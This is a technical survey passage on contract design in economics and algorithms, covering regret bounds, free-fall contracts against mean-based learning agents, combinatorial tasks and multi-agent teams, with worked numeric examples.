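The worst cases for general contracts involve an agent whose number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) reports that regret of order mⁿT^(4/5) is possible over T rounds when there are m outcomes and a fixed number n of actions. This bound is useful only when T is very large. With two actions, ten outcomes and a million rounds, the formula gives 6.3 million, which is more than the principal could lose by paying nothing.

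For an agent who either works or shirks, Poiani and colleagues reduce the rate to T^(2/3) regardless of the number of outcomes, and to about √T if the agent is the same in every round. Their principal already knows the outcome probabilities and the relative costs of the two actions, so she only has to learn how costly effort is for the agents she meets. She again has to choose only one number, how much more the contract pays on average for working than for shirking.

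Chen and colleagues instead assume that costlier actions make good outcomes more likely and that effort has diminishing returns. The number of trial rounds needed to come within ε of the best capped contract then grows only as fixed powers of 1/ε and m. If the power of 1/ε is c, the principal can learn a contract in the trial rounds and use it for the rest, with regret of order T^(c/(c+1)). Poiani and colleagues give this rate as T^(20/21), apart from a factor that depends on m, so c = 20. This exponent is lower than the general one, m/(m + 1), only if there are more than 20 outcomes.

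Zuo's method for identical agents uses shares to find the best general contract. The principal tries each share on a grid many times and records how often each outcome occurs. In the running example, she would see the average reward rise by 4 between shares of 0.24 and 0.25. The new action must therefore cost the agent between 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 and 0.25 × 4 = 1 more than the old one. A second rise, of 2, between 0.49 and 0.50 implies that action 3 costs between 0.98 and 1 more than action 2. With approximate costs and outcome probabilities for every action, she can solve the linear programs described earlier, which give a bonus of slightly more than 3 for a reward of 7. This earns her nearly 3.5 per round, compared with 3 from the best share. The method would miss any action that no share can induce, so Zuo assumes diminishing returns.

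## Agents that learn from past payments, and shares that change

The agent, rather than the principal as in the previous section, now has to learn. The same agent returns in every round and chooses actions based on what they have earned him so far, while the principal knows his costs and expected rewards. Guruganesh and colleagues compare him to a worker who joins a new team and gradually finds out how much effort pays off. The principal can sometimes earn more from him by changing the share over time than by offering any fixed share.

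### How the agent learns

For each action i, the agent keeps a running total σᵢ of what that action would have earned him so far, whether or not he took it. If he sees only the payments he receives, he has to estimate the other totals, but over a long job this makes little difference.

Multiplicative weights is a standard algorithm for turning these totals into choices. In the version that Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) study in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, the agent takes action i with probability

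e^(ησᵢ) / (e^(ησ₁) + … + e^(ησₙ)),

where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. In the running example, with expected rewards of 0, 4 and 6 and costs of 0, 1 and 2, a share of 0.6 earns the agent 0, 1.4 and 1.6 per round from the three actions. After 100 rounds, action 3 is 20 ahead of action 2. With η = 0.1, its weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large, and he takes it with a probability of about 88%. After 300 rounds the probability is 99.8%.

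Multiplicative weights is one of a family of mean-based learning algorithms. A learner who plays T rounds is mean-based if he takes an action with probability at most γ whenever its total payoff so far is more than γT behind another's, where γ goes to zero as T grows. With payoffs of at most 1, a million rounds and η = 0.001, multiplicative weights satisfies this for γ = 0.0053, since an action that is 5,300 behind has a probability of at most e^(−5.3), or 0.5%. The definition depends only on past totals, so today's share affects a mean-based learner only by changing the totals he will use tomorrow.

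Two measures from earlier sections describe how well the agent learns. His regret is how much more he could have gained by always taking the best single action. His swap regret is how much more he could have gained by replacing every use of each action with another, chosen separately for each action. A no-regret learner keeps regret small relative to T, and a no-swap-regret learner keeps both small. Multiplicative weights, with a suitable learning rate, has low regret but can have high swap regret.

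### A constant share

Suppose the principal offers the same share in every round, and some action earns the agent Δ less per round than his best response. If he takes it in a fraction p of the T rounds, his regret is at least pΔT, so p is at most his regret divided by ΔT. At a share of 0.6 in the running example, action 2 earns him 0.2 less than action 3. If his regret over a million rounds is 2,000, he takes action 2 in at most 1% of them. Over enough rounds, a no-regret learner therefore takes his best response almost all the time, and the principal can still find her best constant share from the envelope.

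At a share of exactly 1/2, actions 2 and 3 both earn the agent 1, so a learner has no reason to settle on action 3. The principal can offer 1/2 + x, which costs her up to 6x per round and makes action 3 earn the agent 2x more than action 2. If δ is his average regret per round, he takes action 2 in at most a fraction δ/(2x) of the rounds, and she loses at most 1 each time. Her total loss per round is at most 6x + δ/(2x). This bound is smallest at x = √(δ/12), where it equals 2√(3δ). With a total regret of 2,000 over a million rounds, x is about 0.013 and she loses at most about 0.15 per round, out of the 3 she would earn if he always took action 3 at a share of 1/2.

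The square root also appears beyond this example. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) prove that a principal who knows only a bound on the agent's regret can come within order √δ of what she would earn from an agent who best-responds. They also give a problem in which she cannot get closer than this order.

### Paying for half the job

Guruganesh and colleagues show what happens when the share changes. In their example, a project either fails and is worth 0 or succeeds and is worth 1.

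| | probability of success | cost | threshold share | principal's payoff at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |

The best constant share, which can be either 1/3 or 2/3, earns the principal 1/3 per round. Suppose she instead offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing for the second half. The next table shows how a mean-based learner responds over a job of 1,200 rounds. It leaves out the excess over 2/3 and the learner's slow start, which both matter less the longer the job lasts.

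| | total from action 1 | total from action 2 | total from action 3 | agent's own total | principal's total | principal's total from a constant 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 600 rounds | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| After 900 rounds | 0 | 50 | −50 | 50 | 350 | 300 |
| After 1,200 rounds | 0 | 0 | −200 | 0 | 500 | 400 |

At a share of exactly 2/3, actions 2 and 3 would each earn the agent 1/6 per round, since 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/6 = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The share in the first half is slightly higher, which makes action 3 slightly better, so the agent takes it. The project always succeeds, and the principal keeps about 1/3 per round.

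After round 600 the principal pays the agent nothing, so he bears the full cost of each action. The total for action 3 falls by 1/2 per round and the total for action 2 by only 1/6, so action 2 takes the lead almost at once. Its lead over doing nothing is 100, which takes another 600 rounds to disappear. During those rounds he keeps working at a cost of 1/6 per round, and the principal collects an average of 1/2 per round. Over the whole job she earns (1/3 + 1/2)/2 = 5/12 per round, a quarter more than the best constant share gives her.

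The agent has received 400 and spent 400. He has no regret, because no single action would have earned him more than zero over the 1,200 rounds. His swap regret is 100, because he would have been 100 better off doing nothing in the rounds when he took action 2.

The schedule satisfies limited liability in every round because every payment is zero or more, but the agent can still lose his earlier gains by working unpaid. His low regret keeps his total utility from ending far below zero, because one of the actions he compares himself with has zero cost. An agent who responded to the current contract would have stopped working in round 601.

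### The average share decides

The learner's total for each action depends on the past only through the average share. If the shares over t rounds average ᾱ, the total for action i is t(ᾱRᵢ − cᵢ), which is t times the height of that action's line at ᾱ. A mean-based learner therefore takes the action whose line is highest at the average share so far, while the principal pays the current share. In the example, the average stays at 2/3 until round 600, then falls as 400/t and reaches 1/3 at round 1,200, when the agent is about to give up.

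The envelope also gives the agent's earnings. He always takes the leading action, so his total payoff changes by the same amount as the leader's, and when a new action takes the lead, its total equals the old leader's. His average payoff over the job is therefore the height of the envelope at the final average share, which is zero when that share is 1/3.

The average share moves gradually along a line, since round t changes it by at most 1/t. To move from one action's interval to another's, it must cross every interval in between, so the agent can never skip an action on the envelope, whatever sequence of shares the principal offers.

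Guruganesh and colleagues simplify the analysis by treating time as continuous, so that a schedule is a list of time intervals, each with a constant share and a constant action. They prove that, in the limit, the principal can use a schedule fixed in advance to get as close as she likes to the best continuous-time payoff against every mean-based learner. They also prove that against some mean-based learners she cannot exceed that payoff by any fixed amount per round, even if she adapts her offers to the learner's actions.

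### Turning any schedule into a free fall

Under the best schedule in the example, the principal pays a constant share at first and then nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, and they prove that some free-fall contract is always optimal among schedules whose share can change. The proof turns an arbitrary schedule into a free-fall contract step by step, without reducing the principal's payoff at any step.

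1. Merge neighbouring stretches in which the agent takes the same action, and offer their average share throughout. The total payment stays the same. The average share still moves between the same two points, so the agent's action does not change either.
2. Where the average share rests on a threshold, the agent is indifferent between two neighbouring actions. Raise the share very slightly so that he takes the one with the higher reward. This gains the principal (1 − α) times the difference in reward.
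3. Remove every move upwards. Suppose the agent moves up from one action to the next for the first time. If this happens after the opening stretch, the average share was constant during that stretch and ended on the threshold, so it was on the threshold all along. If it happens later, he had come down from the higher action just before, so the average share began and ended the stretch on the same threshold. In both cases he was indifferent throughout, and step 2 already has him taking the higher action. Only downward moves remain.
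4. Move the payments forward. In the last stretch with a positive share after the opening one, replace that share with a mixture: first the threshold share at which the stretch began, then nothing. During the first part the agent is indifferent, so by step 2 he takes the higher action, and the principal can merge this part with the stretch before it. Repeat until only the opening stretch pays anything.

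Suppose the principal in the example offers 2/3 for 600 rounds and then 1/6 for the next 600, instead of stopping the payments. The agent takes action 2 in the second half, and the principal earns 200 + 600 × 5/6 × 1/2 = 450. Step 4 replaces the second half with 150 rounds at 2/3 and 450 rounds at zero. The shares add up to the same amount, but the agent now takes action 3 for 150 more rounds, and the principal's total rises to 475. She gains by paying earlier because the payments keep the agent at the more productive action while also adding to the totals that keep him working later without pay.

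Step 2 relies on the share being at most 1, since the principal loses money on every unit of reward if the share is higher. Guruganesh and colleagues show that offering a share above 1 for a while and a lower one later does not help her either.

### Searching over pairs of thresholds

The principal still has to choose the opening share and when to stop paying. The opening share should be a threshold αᵢ, for the same reason that a constant share should be. The final average share should also be a threshold. While the average share falls through the interval where the agent takes action k, the principal earns Rₖ per round and pays nothing. If Rₖ is above her average payoff so far, she gains by letting the share fall through the whole interval. If it is below, she should have ended the job at the previous threshold.

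A free fall is therefore fixed by two thresholds, αᵢ at the start and αⱼ at the end, with αⱼ no higher than αᵢ. She pays for a fraction αⱼ/αᵢ of the rounds. During the fall, the average share reaches the threshold αₖ at a fraction αⱼ/αₖ of the job, so her average payoff is

(αⱼ/αᵢ)(1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ + Σₖ αⱼ(1/αₖ − 1/αₖ₊₁)Rₖ,

where the sum runs over the actions from j to i − 1. With n thresholds there are at most n(n + 1)/2 pairs to compare. A pair with αⱼ = αᵢ is a constant share, so the search also shows whether changing the share is worthwhile.

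In the running example, the best constant share earns the principal 3 per round. The principal can instead pay a share of 1/2 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards, so that the average share falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The principal then earns 3 per round in the first half and 4 in the second, an average of ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5. This happens to equal what the best contract with a separate payment for every outcome earns from an agent who best-responds. The agent gains 1 per round in the first half and loses 1 per round in the second.

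If the agent can only work or idle, the principal cannot gain by changing the share over time. An agent who stops working can only idle, so there is no easier work for him to do unpaid. Guruganesh and colleagues derive the result from the equivalence of regret and swap regret when there are only two actions.

### Why the argument fails for general contracts

When each outcome has its own payment, the average contract is a point in a space with one dimension per outcome. The region where a given action is best for the agent can border many other such regions, so the agent no longer has to pass through the actions in a fixed order. Step 2 also fails, because the costlier of two neighbouring actions may leave the principal with less.

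Part of the result still holds if the principal picks any list of payments and changes only its scale, for example by halving every payment. The average contract then stays on a line, and a free fall is again optimal. Guruganesh and colleagues replace step 2 with a comparison. If a schedule stays at a threshold for a while, she could either spend all the time up to the end of that pause at the threshold, or remove the pause and stretch the earlier part to fill the time. The original payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from these two alternatives, so at least one of them is at least as good as the original.

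Without that restriction, a free fall is not always optimal. Guruganesh and colleagues found a counterexample by computer search, with four actions and four outcomes. The rewards are 0, 1, 1.6 and 2, the costs are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and the highest welfare is 0.78.

| Contract against a mean-based learner | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Best constant share | 0.60 |
| Best changing share | 0.675 |
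| Best free fall with separate payments | at most 0.753 |
| A more complicated schedule with separate payments | at least 0.764 |

The last difference is about 1.5%, so the simple form is nearly as good in this case. The gap between shares and separate payments is much larger.

Finding the best schedule is also harder. For a given sequence of actions, a linear program finds the best payments and durations. A free fall can only pass through actions in decreasing order of cost, so there are at most 2ⁿ sequences to try. For other schedules, Guruganesh and colleagues know of no limit on how long the sequence may need to be, and they leave open whether any algorithm can compute the optimum.

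In arbitrary games the corresponding problem is intractable. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan against a multiplicative weights learner that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one. Their proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to planners who may randomise in each round. These theorems do not settle the question for contracts, which have more structure than arbitrary games. They do show how much a restriction to shares simplifies the principal's problem, since the principal then has only one number to vary over time instead of many.

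### If she does not know when the job ends

The free fall in the example is planned for exactly 1,200 rounds. If the job ends after 600, the principal has earned the same as with a constant share. If it lasts longer than planned and she still pays nothing, the agent stops working, and by round 1,500 her average earnings are back to 1/3.

The principal could keep her lead of 100 by returning to a constant share of slightly more than 1/3 after round 1,200, which keeps the agent at action 2 and earns her 1/3 per round from then on. The lead no longer grows, so it falls from 25% of what a constant share would have earned by round 1,200 to 2.5% by round 12,000.

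Guruganesh and colleagues prove that something like this must happen to any schedule, even a random one. Suppose the job may end at any time between T and γT, where γ is now the ratio of the longest to the shortest possible length, and the principal wants to be ahead by a fraction ε whenever it ends. Their proof tracks a quantity equal to the height of the envelope at the average share, which is also the agent's average payoff. At any time, her lead per round is at most the average of this height so far minus its current value. To stay ahead she must keep lowering the height, which cannot go below zero.

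In the example, the envelope's height is at most 1/6. To stay 10% ahead of the best constant share, which earns her 1/3, the principal must use up about 0.023 of that height each time the length of the job doubles, so she can do this for at most about seven doublings. In general, no schedule can keep her ahead by a fraction ε if γ is greater than e^(H/(εU)), where H is the envelope's greatest height, reached at the highest threshold, and U is the payoff from the best constant share. For the example with ε = 0.1, this bound is e⁵, or about 148, but the true limit may be much lower.

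The principal can keep some of the gain when she is mildly uncertain about how long the interaction will last. If a changing share beats a constant one when the length is known, she can guarantee some advantage for any finite γ, sometimes by choosing at random between schedules with different planned end dates. The advantage that Guruganesh and colleagues prove shrinks as γ grows.

### Learners she cannot exploit

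Against a no-swap-regret learner, the principal can earn at most slightly more per round than the best constant share would give her, and any excess vanishes as the job gets longer. In the rounds where the agent takes action i, he would have gained little by switching to another action, because his swap regret is low. The average share ᾱᵢ in those rounds therefore cannot be much below the threshold αᵢ, so the principal's average payoff (1 − ᾱᵢ)Rᵢ is at most slightly more than (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ, which she could earn with a constant share. In the free fall, the agent's swap regret is not low, because he takes action 2 in rounds where the average share is zero.

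The same argument bounds the principal's extra payoff. If ᾱᵢ is below the threshold by d, the agent forgoes d(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) per round by not taking the action below, and the principal gains dRᵢ from the lower pay. In the running example, the ratio of her gain to his loss is 4/4 = 1 for action 2 and 6/2 = 3 for action 3, so her extra payoff is at most three times his average swap regret.

Lin and Chen prove a bound of this kind for what they call generalised principal-agent problems. The principal chooses a decision, such as a list of payments, from a convex set, and the agent chooses one of finitely many actions. Both payoffs are linear in the principal's decision. The class includes contracts, Stackelberg games and Bayesian persuasion, in which an informed sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver. In their model the agent commits to his action in each round before the principal makes her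 decision, so he cannot see the current terms when he chooses.

If δ is now the agent's average swap regret, the principal's average payoff exceeds what a best-responding agent would give her by at most order δ, even if she knows the agent's algorithm. Against some learners with this level of regret, her payoff may fall short by order √δ. The shortfall can be larger than the gain because a learner whose average loss is δ may take an action that is worse for him by √δ in a fraction √δ of the rounds, and the principal can lose a large part of her payoff in each of those rounds.

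The proof treats the agent's own choice of action as an extra signal from the principal. A no-swap-regret learner is then an agent in a one-shot game who responds almost optimally to every signal. The principal cannot do much better against him than against one who responds exactly optimally.

Mean-based learners also lack this protection in the wider class. In one of Lin and Chen's persuasion problems, a sender can earn at most zero on average from a receiver who best-responds. Against a mean-based learner, she can send signal 1 in one state of the world and signal 2 in the other for the first half of the rounds, then swap the signals. The receiver's cumulative payoffs adjust slowly to the swap, so the sender earns almost 1/2 per round on average.

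The bound assumes that the agent has no private information. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions and other games in which the learner privately knows his own type. In these games, the other side can sometimes do much better than the benchmark, even against a no-swap-regret learner. The agent of unknown skill from an earlier section also has a private type, and Guruganesh and colleagues list finding the best changing contract for him as an open problem.

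### When both sides gain

A free fall does not always make the agent worse off. In the earlier example, the certain rewards are 1, 10 and 100, the costs are 0, 8.1 and 97.2, and the principal earns 1 at each of the thresholds 0, 0.9 and 0.99. If the first reward is very slightly higher, her best constant share is zero. The agent then takes the costless action and earns nothing, and welfare is about 1.

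Over 1,100 rounds, the principal could instead offer a share of 0.99 for the first 1,000 rounds and zero for the last 100. The agent takes action 3 while she pays and action 2 afterwards.

| | principal's average payoff | agent's average payoff | average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant share (zero) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 for 1,000 rounds, then zero for 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The principal earns 1 per round at first and 10 per round during the fall. The agent earns 1.8 per round and then loses 8.1 per round, which leaves him with 990 in total. She does not let him fall to the first action, because it would bring her only about 1 per round, less than her average so far. His average payoff per round is the height of the envelope at a share of 0.9, where the fall stops.

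A constant share of 0.99 would also have produced high welfare, but the principal had no reason to choose it because almost all of the extra welfare would have gone to the agent. Lowering the share later lets her keep some of that welfare. A no-swap-regret learner would not work for free at the end, so she would offer him a share of zero from the start. He would then earn nothing, so the agent does better here with the less careful algorithm.

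Guruganesh and colleagues extend this to n actions whose rewards double from each one to the next. Compared with the best constant share, the best free fall raises welfare by a factor of order n and the agent's payoff by a factor of order log n. The principal's average payoff is of order n, so she stops the fall once the next reward is too small to raise it, which happens no lower than about action ½ log₂ n. The agent's average payoff there is about ¼ log₂ n, compared with 3/2 under the constant contract they use as a benchmark. As printed, their cheapest action also brings in 2 at no cost, so the principal would do better with a share of zero than with that contract. The agent's payoff under the constant share would then be zero, and both sides would still gain from the free fall. The result still holds after small independent changes to all the rewards.

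## Many possible actions and many agents

The methods described so far start from a short list of actions. A contractor who can do any combination of 30 jobs on a house has more than a billion possible actions, and each is a separate line on the principal's graph. If the principal hires several contractors for one project, she must also set a share for each, and what one does can change how much the others' work is worth.

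### One agent who combines tasks

*Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent who can carry out any subset S of n tasks. The project succeeds with probability f(S), and success is worth 1 to the principal, so f(S) is also the expected reward. The agent bears the total cost c(S), so with a revenue share α his expected payoff is αf(S) − c(S), a line in α. Since failure is worth nothing, a revenue share is still the best contract of any kind. The principal only has to compare the corners of the upper envelope of these lines, but up to 2ⁿ lines could be on it.

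If the tasks' effects are additive, the agent takes on each task as soon as his share of its contribution covers its cost, whatever else he is doing. Each task therefore has one threshold, so 30 tasks give at most 30 corners.

Tasks that partly replace each other produce more corners. In an example from *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types*, one task brings in 2 at a cost of 0.7, another brings in 3 at a cost of 7/6, and the two together bring in only 4. The agent takes on the first task at a share of 0.35, switches to the second at about 0.47, and does both from 0.7. The principal earns 1.3, 1.6 and 1.2 at these corners, so she does best by offering about 0.47, which leads the agent to do only the second task.

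At each corner in this example, the agent either adds a task or replaces a cheaper one with a costlier one. Dütting and colleagues prove that this holds, apart from ties, whenever f has a property called gross substitutes. The term comes from market theory, where it describes a buyer who never gives up one good because another has become more expensive. It applies here because an agent with share α chooses the same tasks as a buyer who must pay c/α for each. If the tasks are ranked by cost from 1 to n, the sum of the ranks of the tasks the agent does rises by at least 1 at each corner and cannot exceed n(n + 1)/2, so 30 tasks give at most 465 corners.

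Gross substitutes is a special case of diminishing returns, or submodularity, where a task adds less the more tasks the agent already does. Submodular functions in general can have exponentially many corners. Dütting and colleagues construct one with n tasks and 2ⁿ − 1 corners, the most possible, by adding one task at a time. Each new task achieves most of what the old ones do. As the share rises, the agent goes through every combination of the old tasks, then drops them all for the new task, because they add little to it. At still higher shares, that little is worth the cost, so he goes through all the combinations again alongside the new task. Each new task therefore more than doubles the number of corners.

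If the tasks reinforce each other, a higher share only adds to the tasks the agent does, so the envelope has at most n corners. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023) shows that the principal can find the best share efficiently in this case. *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* covers both this case and gross substitutes with a single class of functions, for which the envelope has at most order n² corners. It conjectures that, under mild conditions, no broader class keeps the number of corners manageable.

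### Exact and approximate answers

The principal also has to predict what the agent will do at a given share, which can be hard even with few corners. Suppose three tasks are worth 3, 5 and 7, their total value is capped at 10, and each costs the agent 1% of its value. The first and third tasks add up to exactly 10, so a share of 0.01 is enough and the principal keeps 9.9. If the third task is worth 8 instead, no combination adds up to exactly 10. At a share of 0.01 the agent stops at 8, and the principal has to offer 0.015 before he does tasks worth 11 to reach the cap. Finding the best share therefore also determines whether some of the task values add up to the cap. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so the principal's problem is too.

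An agent who cannot solve this puzzle himself will not respond as the model assumes. But his difficulty only partly explains why the optimum is hard to find. Klimm and colleagues report a later proof that, for some submodular rewards, a principal who can look up the agent's best response to any share still needs exponentially many look-ups to find the exact optimum.

An approximately optimal share is much easier to find. Dütting and colleagues have the principal try the shares at which she keeps 0.95, 0.95², 0.95³ and so on. Rounding the best share up to the next one on this list reduces what she keeps of each reward by at most 5%, and the expected reward from the agent's action cannot fall. If all rewards and costs are multiples of 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth), trying 271 shares is enough to get within 5% of the optimum, even if the envelope has a billion corners.

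### Continuous effort and sequential tasks

Klimm and colleagues let the agent divide his effort among n activities that share limited capacity. If costs are proportional to effort, the principal needs to check only on the order of n² shares. With quadratic costs, the agent shifts effort gradually as the share rises, and his response can change slope exponentially many times. In their example with two activities, the agent has three hours, at most one of which can go to the first activity. An hour on the first activity brings in 27 and an hour on the second 81, and working x₁ and x₂ hours costs him ½x₁² + 3x₂². At a share of 4/27, he spends one hour on the first and two on the second, and the principal earns 161. As the share rises further, her payoff falls, then recovers as he moves the hour on the first activity to the second, and reaches 162 at a share of 1/3.

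With many activities, finding the exact best share is NP-hard, even though the agent's response to any given share is easy to compute. Under quadratic costs, however, the principal never needs a share α above 1/2. Raising α by some factor raises the expected reward R by at most the same factor, so her payoff (1 − α)R grows no faster than α(1 − α), which falls once α exceeds 1/2. She can get within a fraction ε of the optimum by trying about 1/ε shares.

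A different difficulty arises when the agent learns as he works. In *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids*, Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026) describe an agent who surveys possible investments one at a time, paying to learn each one's value before deciding whether to continue. He then hands over the best permitted set of those he has surveyed. The principal has only a moderate number of candidate shares to compare, but she may be unable to compute her expected payoff from each. Pashkovich and colleagues show that doing so is essentially as hard as computing the probability that a network with unreliable links stays connected. If the rules limit only how many investments he may choose from each of several nested groups, she can compute the best share efficiently. If the investments are links in a network and he may not choose a set that contains a loop, the problem is #P-hard, meaning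 at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. She can still estimate her payoffs by simulation in some cases, for instance when the investments have similar expected values.

### Several agents and one joint reward

When several agents work on the same project, the principal sees only whether it succeeds. In *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022), each agent i either works, at a cost of cᵢ, or idles. If the agents in S work, the project succeeds with probability f(S). When it succeeds, the principal earns 1 and pays agent i a share αᵢ, whether or not he worked.

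Suppose everyone in S is working. Agent i gets αᵢf(S) − cᵢ if he continues and αᵢf(S without i) if he stops. He continues if

αᵢ ≥ cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S without i)),

which is his cost divided by his marginal contribution, the amount he adds to the others' chance of success. At these smallest shares, the principal's payoff is

(1 − sum of the shares) × f(S).

For example, suppose two agents working alone would succeed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, at costs of 0.08 and 0.06. Hiring only the first requires a share of 0.08/0.4 = 0.2 and earns the principal 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Whether she should hire both depends on how well they work together.

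| Probability of success together | First agent's share | Second agent's share | Principal's payoff from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (effects add up) | 0.08/0.4 = 0.2 | 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| 0.5 (they overlap) | 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 | 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 (they reinforce each other) | 0.08/0.6 ≈ 0.13 | 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 | 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.67 |

In the second row, the two agents together would create welfare of 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the first agent alone. But the first agent could idle and still collect 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 from the second's work, so his net pay for working has to be at least 0.12. The second could likewise idle and collect 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so his has to be at least 0.24. These amounts add up to the full 0.36, which leaves nothing for the principal, so she is better off hiring only the first agent.

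This is free-riding, and the overlap makes it worse. Each agent adds less, so he needs a larger share, and a larger share is also worth more to an agent who idles. In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues cite Holmström's 1982 article on moral hazard in teams as the classic treatment of the subject.

### A share of one's own output

Free-riding disappears if the principal can see each agent's output and pays him only for that. Suppose the two agents work on separate projects, each worth 1, with the same probabilities and costs as before. If each receives 0.2 of his own project's reward, the principal keeps 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If each instead receives 0.2 of the total, she keeps 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, because she also pays each agent for the other's successes.

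The difference grows with the number of agents. Suppose that each of 20 agents adds 0.05 to the expected reward at a cost of 0.01, so each needs a share of 0.2. If they share one joint reward, paying five of them would use up all of it. The principal does best by hiring two or three, which leaves her 0.06. If she instead pays each agent 0.2 of his own output, she can hire all 20 and keep 0.8 in expectation.

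When agents are paid from a joint reward, their shares must add up to at most 1, or the principal pays out more than she receives. If each agent is instead paid a share of their own output, the shares can add up to more than 1, so a single α can apply to everyone, as in the game of Tłuczek and colleagues. As long as the total output is the sum of the agents' outputs, the principal's graph is the sum of one saw-tooth per agent, and it has at most as many corners as the agents' saw-teeth combined. Linear contracts therefore stay simple to analyse with any number of agents, if the principal can tell who produced what.

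The principal's reward is not always the sum of the agents' outputs. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) studies a principal who sees every agent's outcome but whose reward depends on all of them jointly, like a firm whose salespeople compete for the same customers. She may set a separate payment for each outcome. Each agent's pay depends only on his own action, so no one can free-ride, but it is still hard to decide how much effort to buy from each agent. If returns diminish, it is NP-hard even to guarantee her a reasonable fraction of the best profit. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that secures about 63% of the best contract's expected reward before payments, apart from a small error. This guarantee is weak when pay takes up most of the reward.

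### Choosing the team

With one joint reward and n agents, the principal can choose among 2ⁿ teams. She can get almost any team to work if she pays enough, whereas a single agent who combines tasks may never choose some sets of tasks, whatever share she offers. Dütting and colleagues show that finding the best team is NP-hard even when each agent adds a fixed amount to the reward. In that case, each agent also uses up a fixed part of the principal's share, so the problem resembles packing a bag with valuable but heavy items. As with packing, an efficient algorithm can get as close to the optimum as she likes.

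With diminishing returns, an efficient algorithm can find a team that earns the principal at least a fixed fraction of the optimum. It relies on testing whether mᵢ² ≥ 2cᵢf(S) for every member i of a team S, where mᵢ is agent i's marginal contribution to the team. If so, agent i's share cᵢ/mᵢ is at most mᵢ/(2f(S)). Under diminishing returns the contributions add up to at most f(S), so the shares add up to at most 1/2 and the principal keeps at least half of the reward.

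To find such a team, the algorithm sets a notional price for each agent, proportional to the square root of his cost, and picks the team with the largest reward minus prices. It then removes members until the team passes the test. If returns diminish, removing a member cannot reduce what the others contribute. Dütting and colleagues prove that a similar argument works for the broader class of XOS functions, where f(S) is the highest of several additive scores. Feldman explains that the extension requires a new result showing that the algorithm can shrink a team without reducing the remaining members' contributions too much.

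*Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) reports that, for submodular rewards, the first proofs guaranteed the principal only 1/258 of the optimum, or 1/642.7 if she can only look up f(S) for one team at a time. The paper raises these guarantees to 1/3.287 and 1/6.128, or about 30% and 16%. Dütting and colleagues show that no efficient method can always come within about 3% of the optimum, by constructing cases in which telling the best fifth of the agents from the rest takes exponentially many look-ups.

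The table compares a team with a single agent. "Subadditive" means that two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone.

| How efforts combine | One agent, n tasks: corners | Team of n agents: what efficient methods achieve |
|---|---|---|
| additive | at most n | any desired accuracy |
| gross substitutes | at most n(n + 1)/2 | a constant factor, but not any desired accuracy |
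| submodular | up to 2ⁿ − 1 | a constant factor, but not any desired accuracy |
| XOS | up to 2ⁿ − 1 | a constant factor, but not any desired accuracy |
| subadditive | up to 2ⁿ − 1 | a factor of order √n, and no better |
| supermodular (efforts reinforce each other) | at most n | no constant factor |

The last row shows how much a second agent changes. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) considers two agents who can each combine several tasks that reinforce one another. If the principal fixes one agent's share and raises the other's, the outcome changes only a few times. If she raises one share and lowers the other by the same amount, it can change exponentially many times. Ezra and colleagues use this to show that even deciding whether she can make any profit is NP-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee her a fixed fraction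 of the optimum unless P = NP. In other cases with two agents, the principal has few candidate pairs of shares, but finding them or determining the best outcome they can lead to is hard.

For submodular and XOS rewards, *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) proves that, despite free-riding, the principal's best payoff is within a constant factor of the best welfare among teams whose shares add up to at most 1. In the example with 20 agents, the best such team has five members and produces welfare of 0.2, while the principal's best payoff is 0.06. All 20 agents would produce welfare of 0.8, but their shares would add up to more than 1.

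### Equal pay and agents who arrive one by one

Many employers have to pay everyone on a team the same. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the additive case easy to solve again. The principal can try each agent's required share as the common share. For each share and team size, she considers the agents who contribute most among those willing to work for that share. She then has at most n² teams to compare.

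When contributions overlap, equal pay does not remove the computational difficulty, because the best contracts in the known hard cases already pay equal shares. In the worst case, equal pay reduces the principal's profit by a factor of order log n / log log n, even when contributions add up. For n = 1,000 agents this is only about 3.6, ignoring constants. For subadditive rewards the factor can be of order √n.

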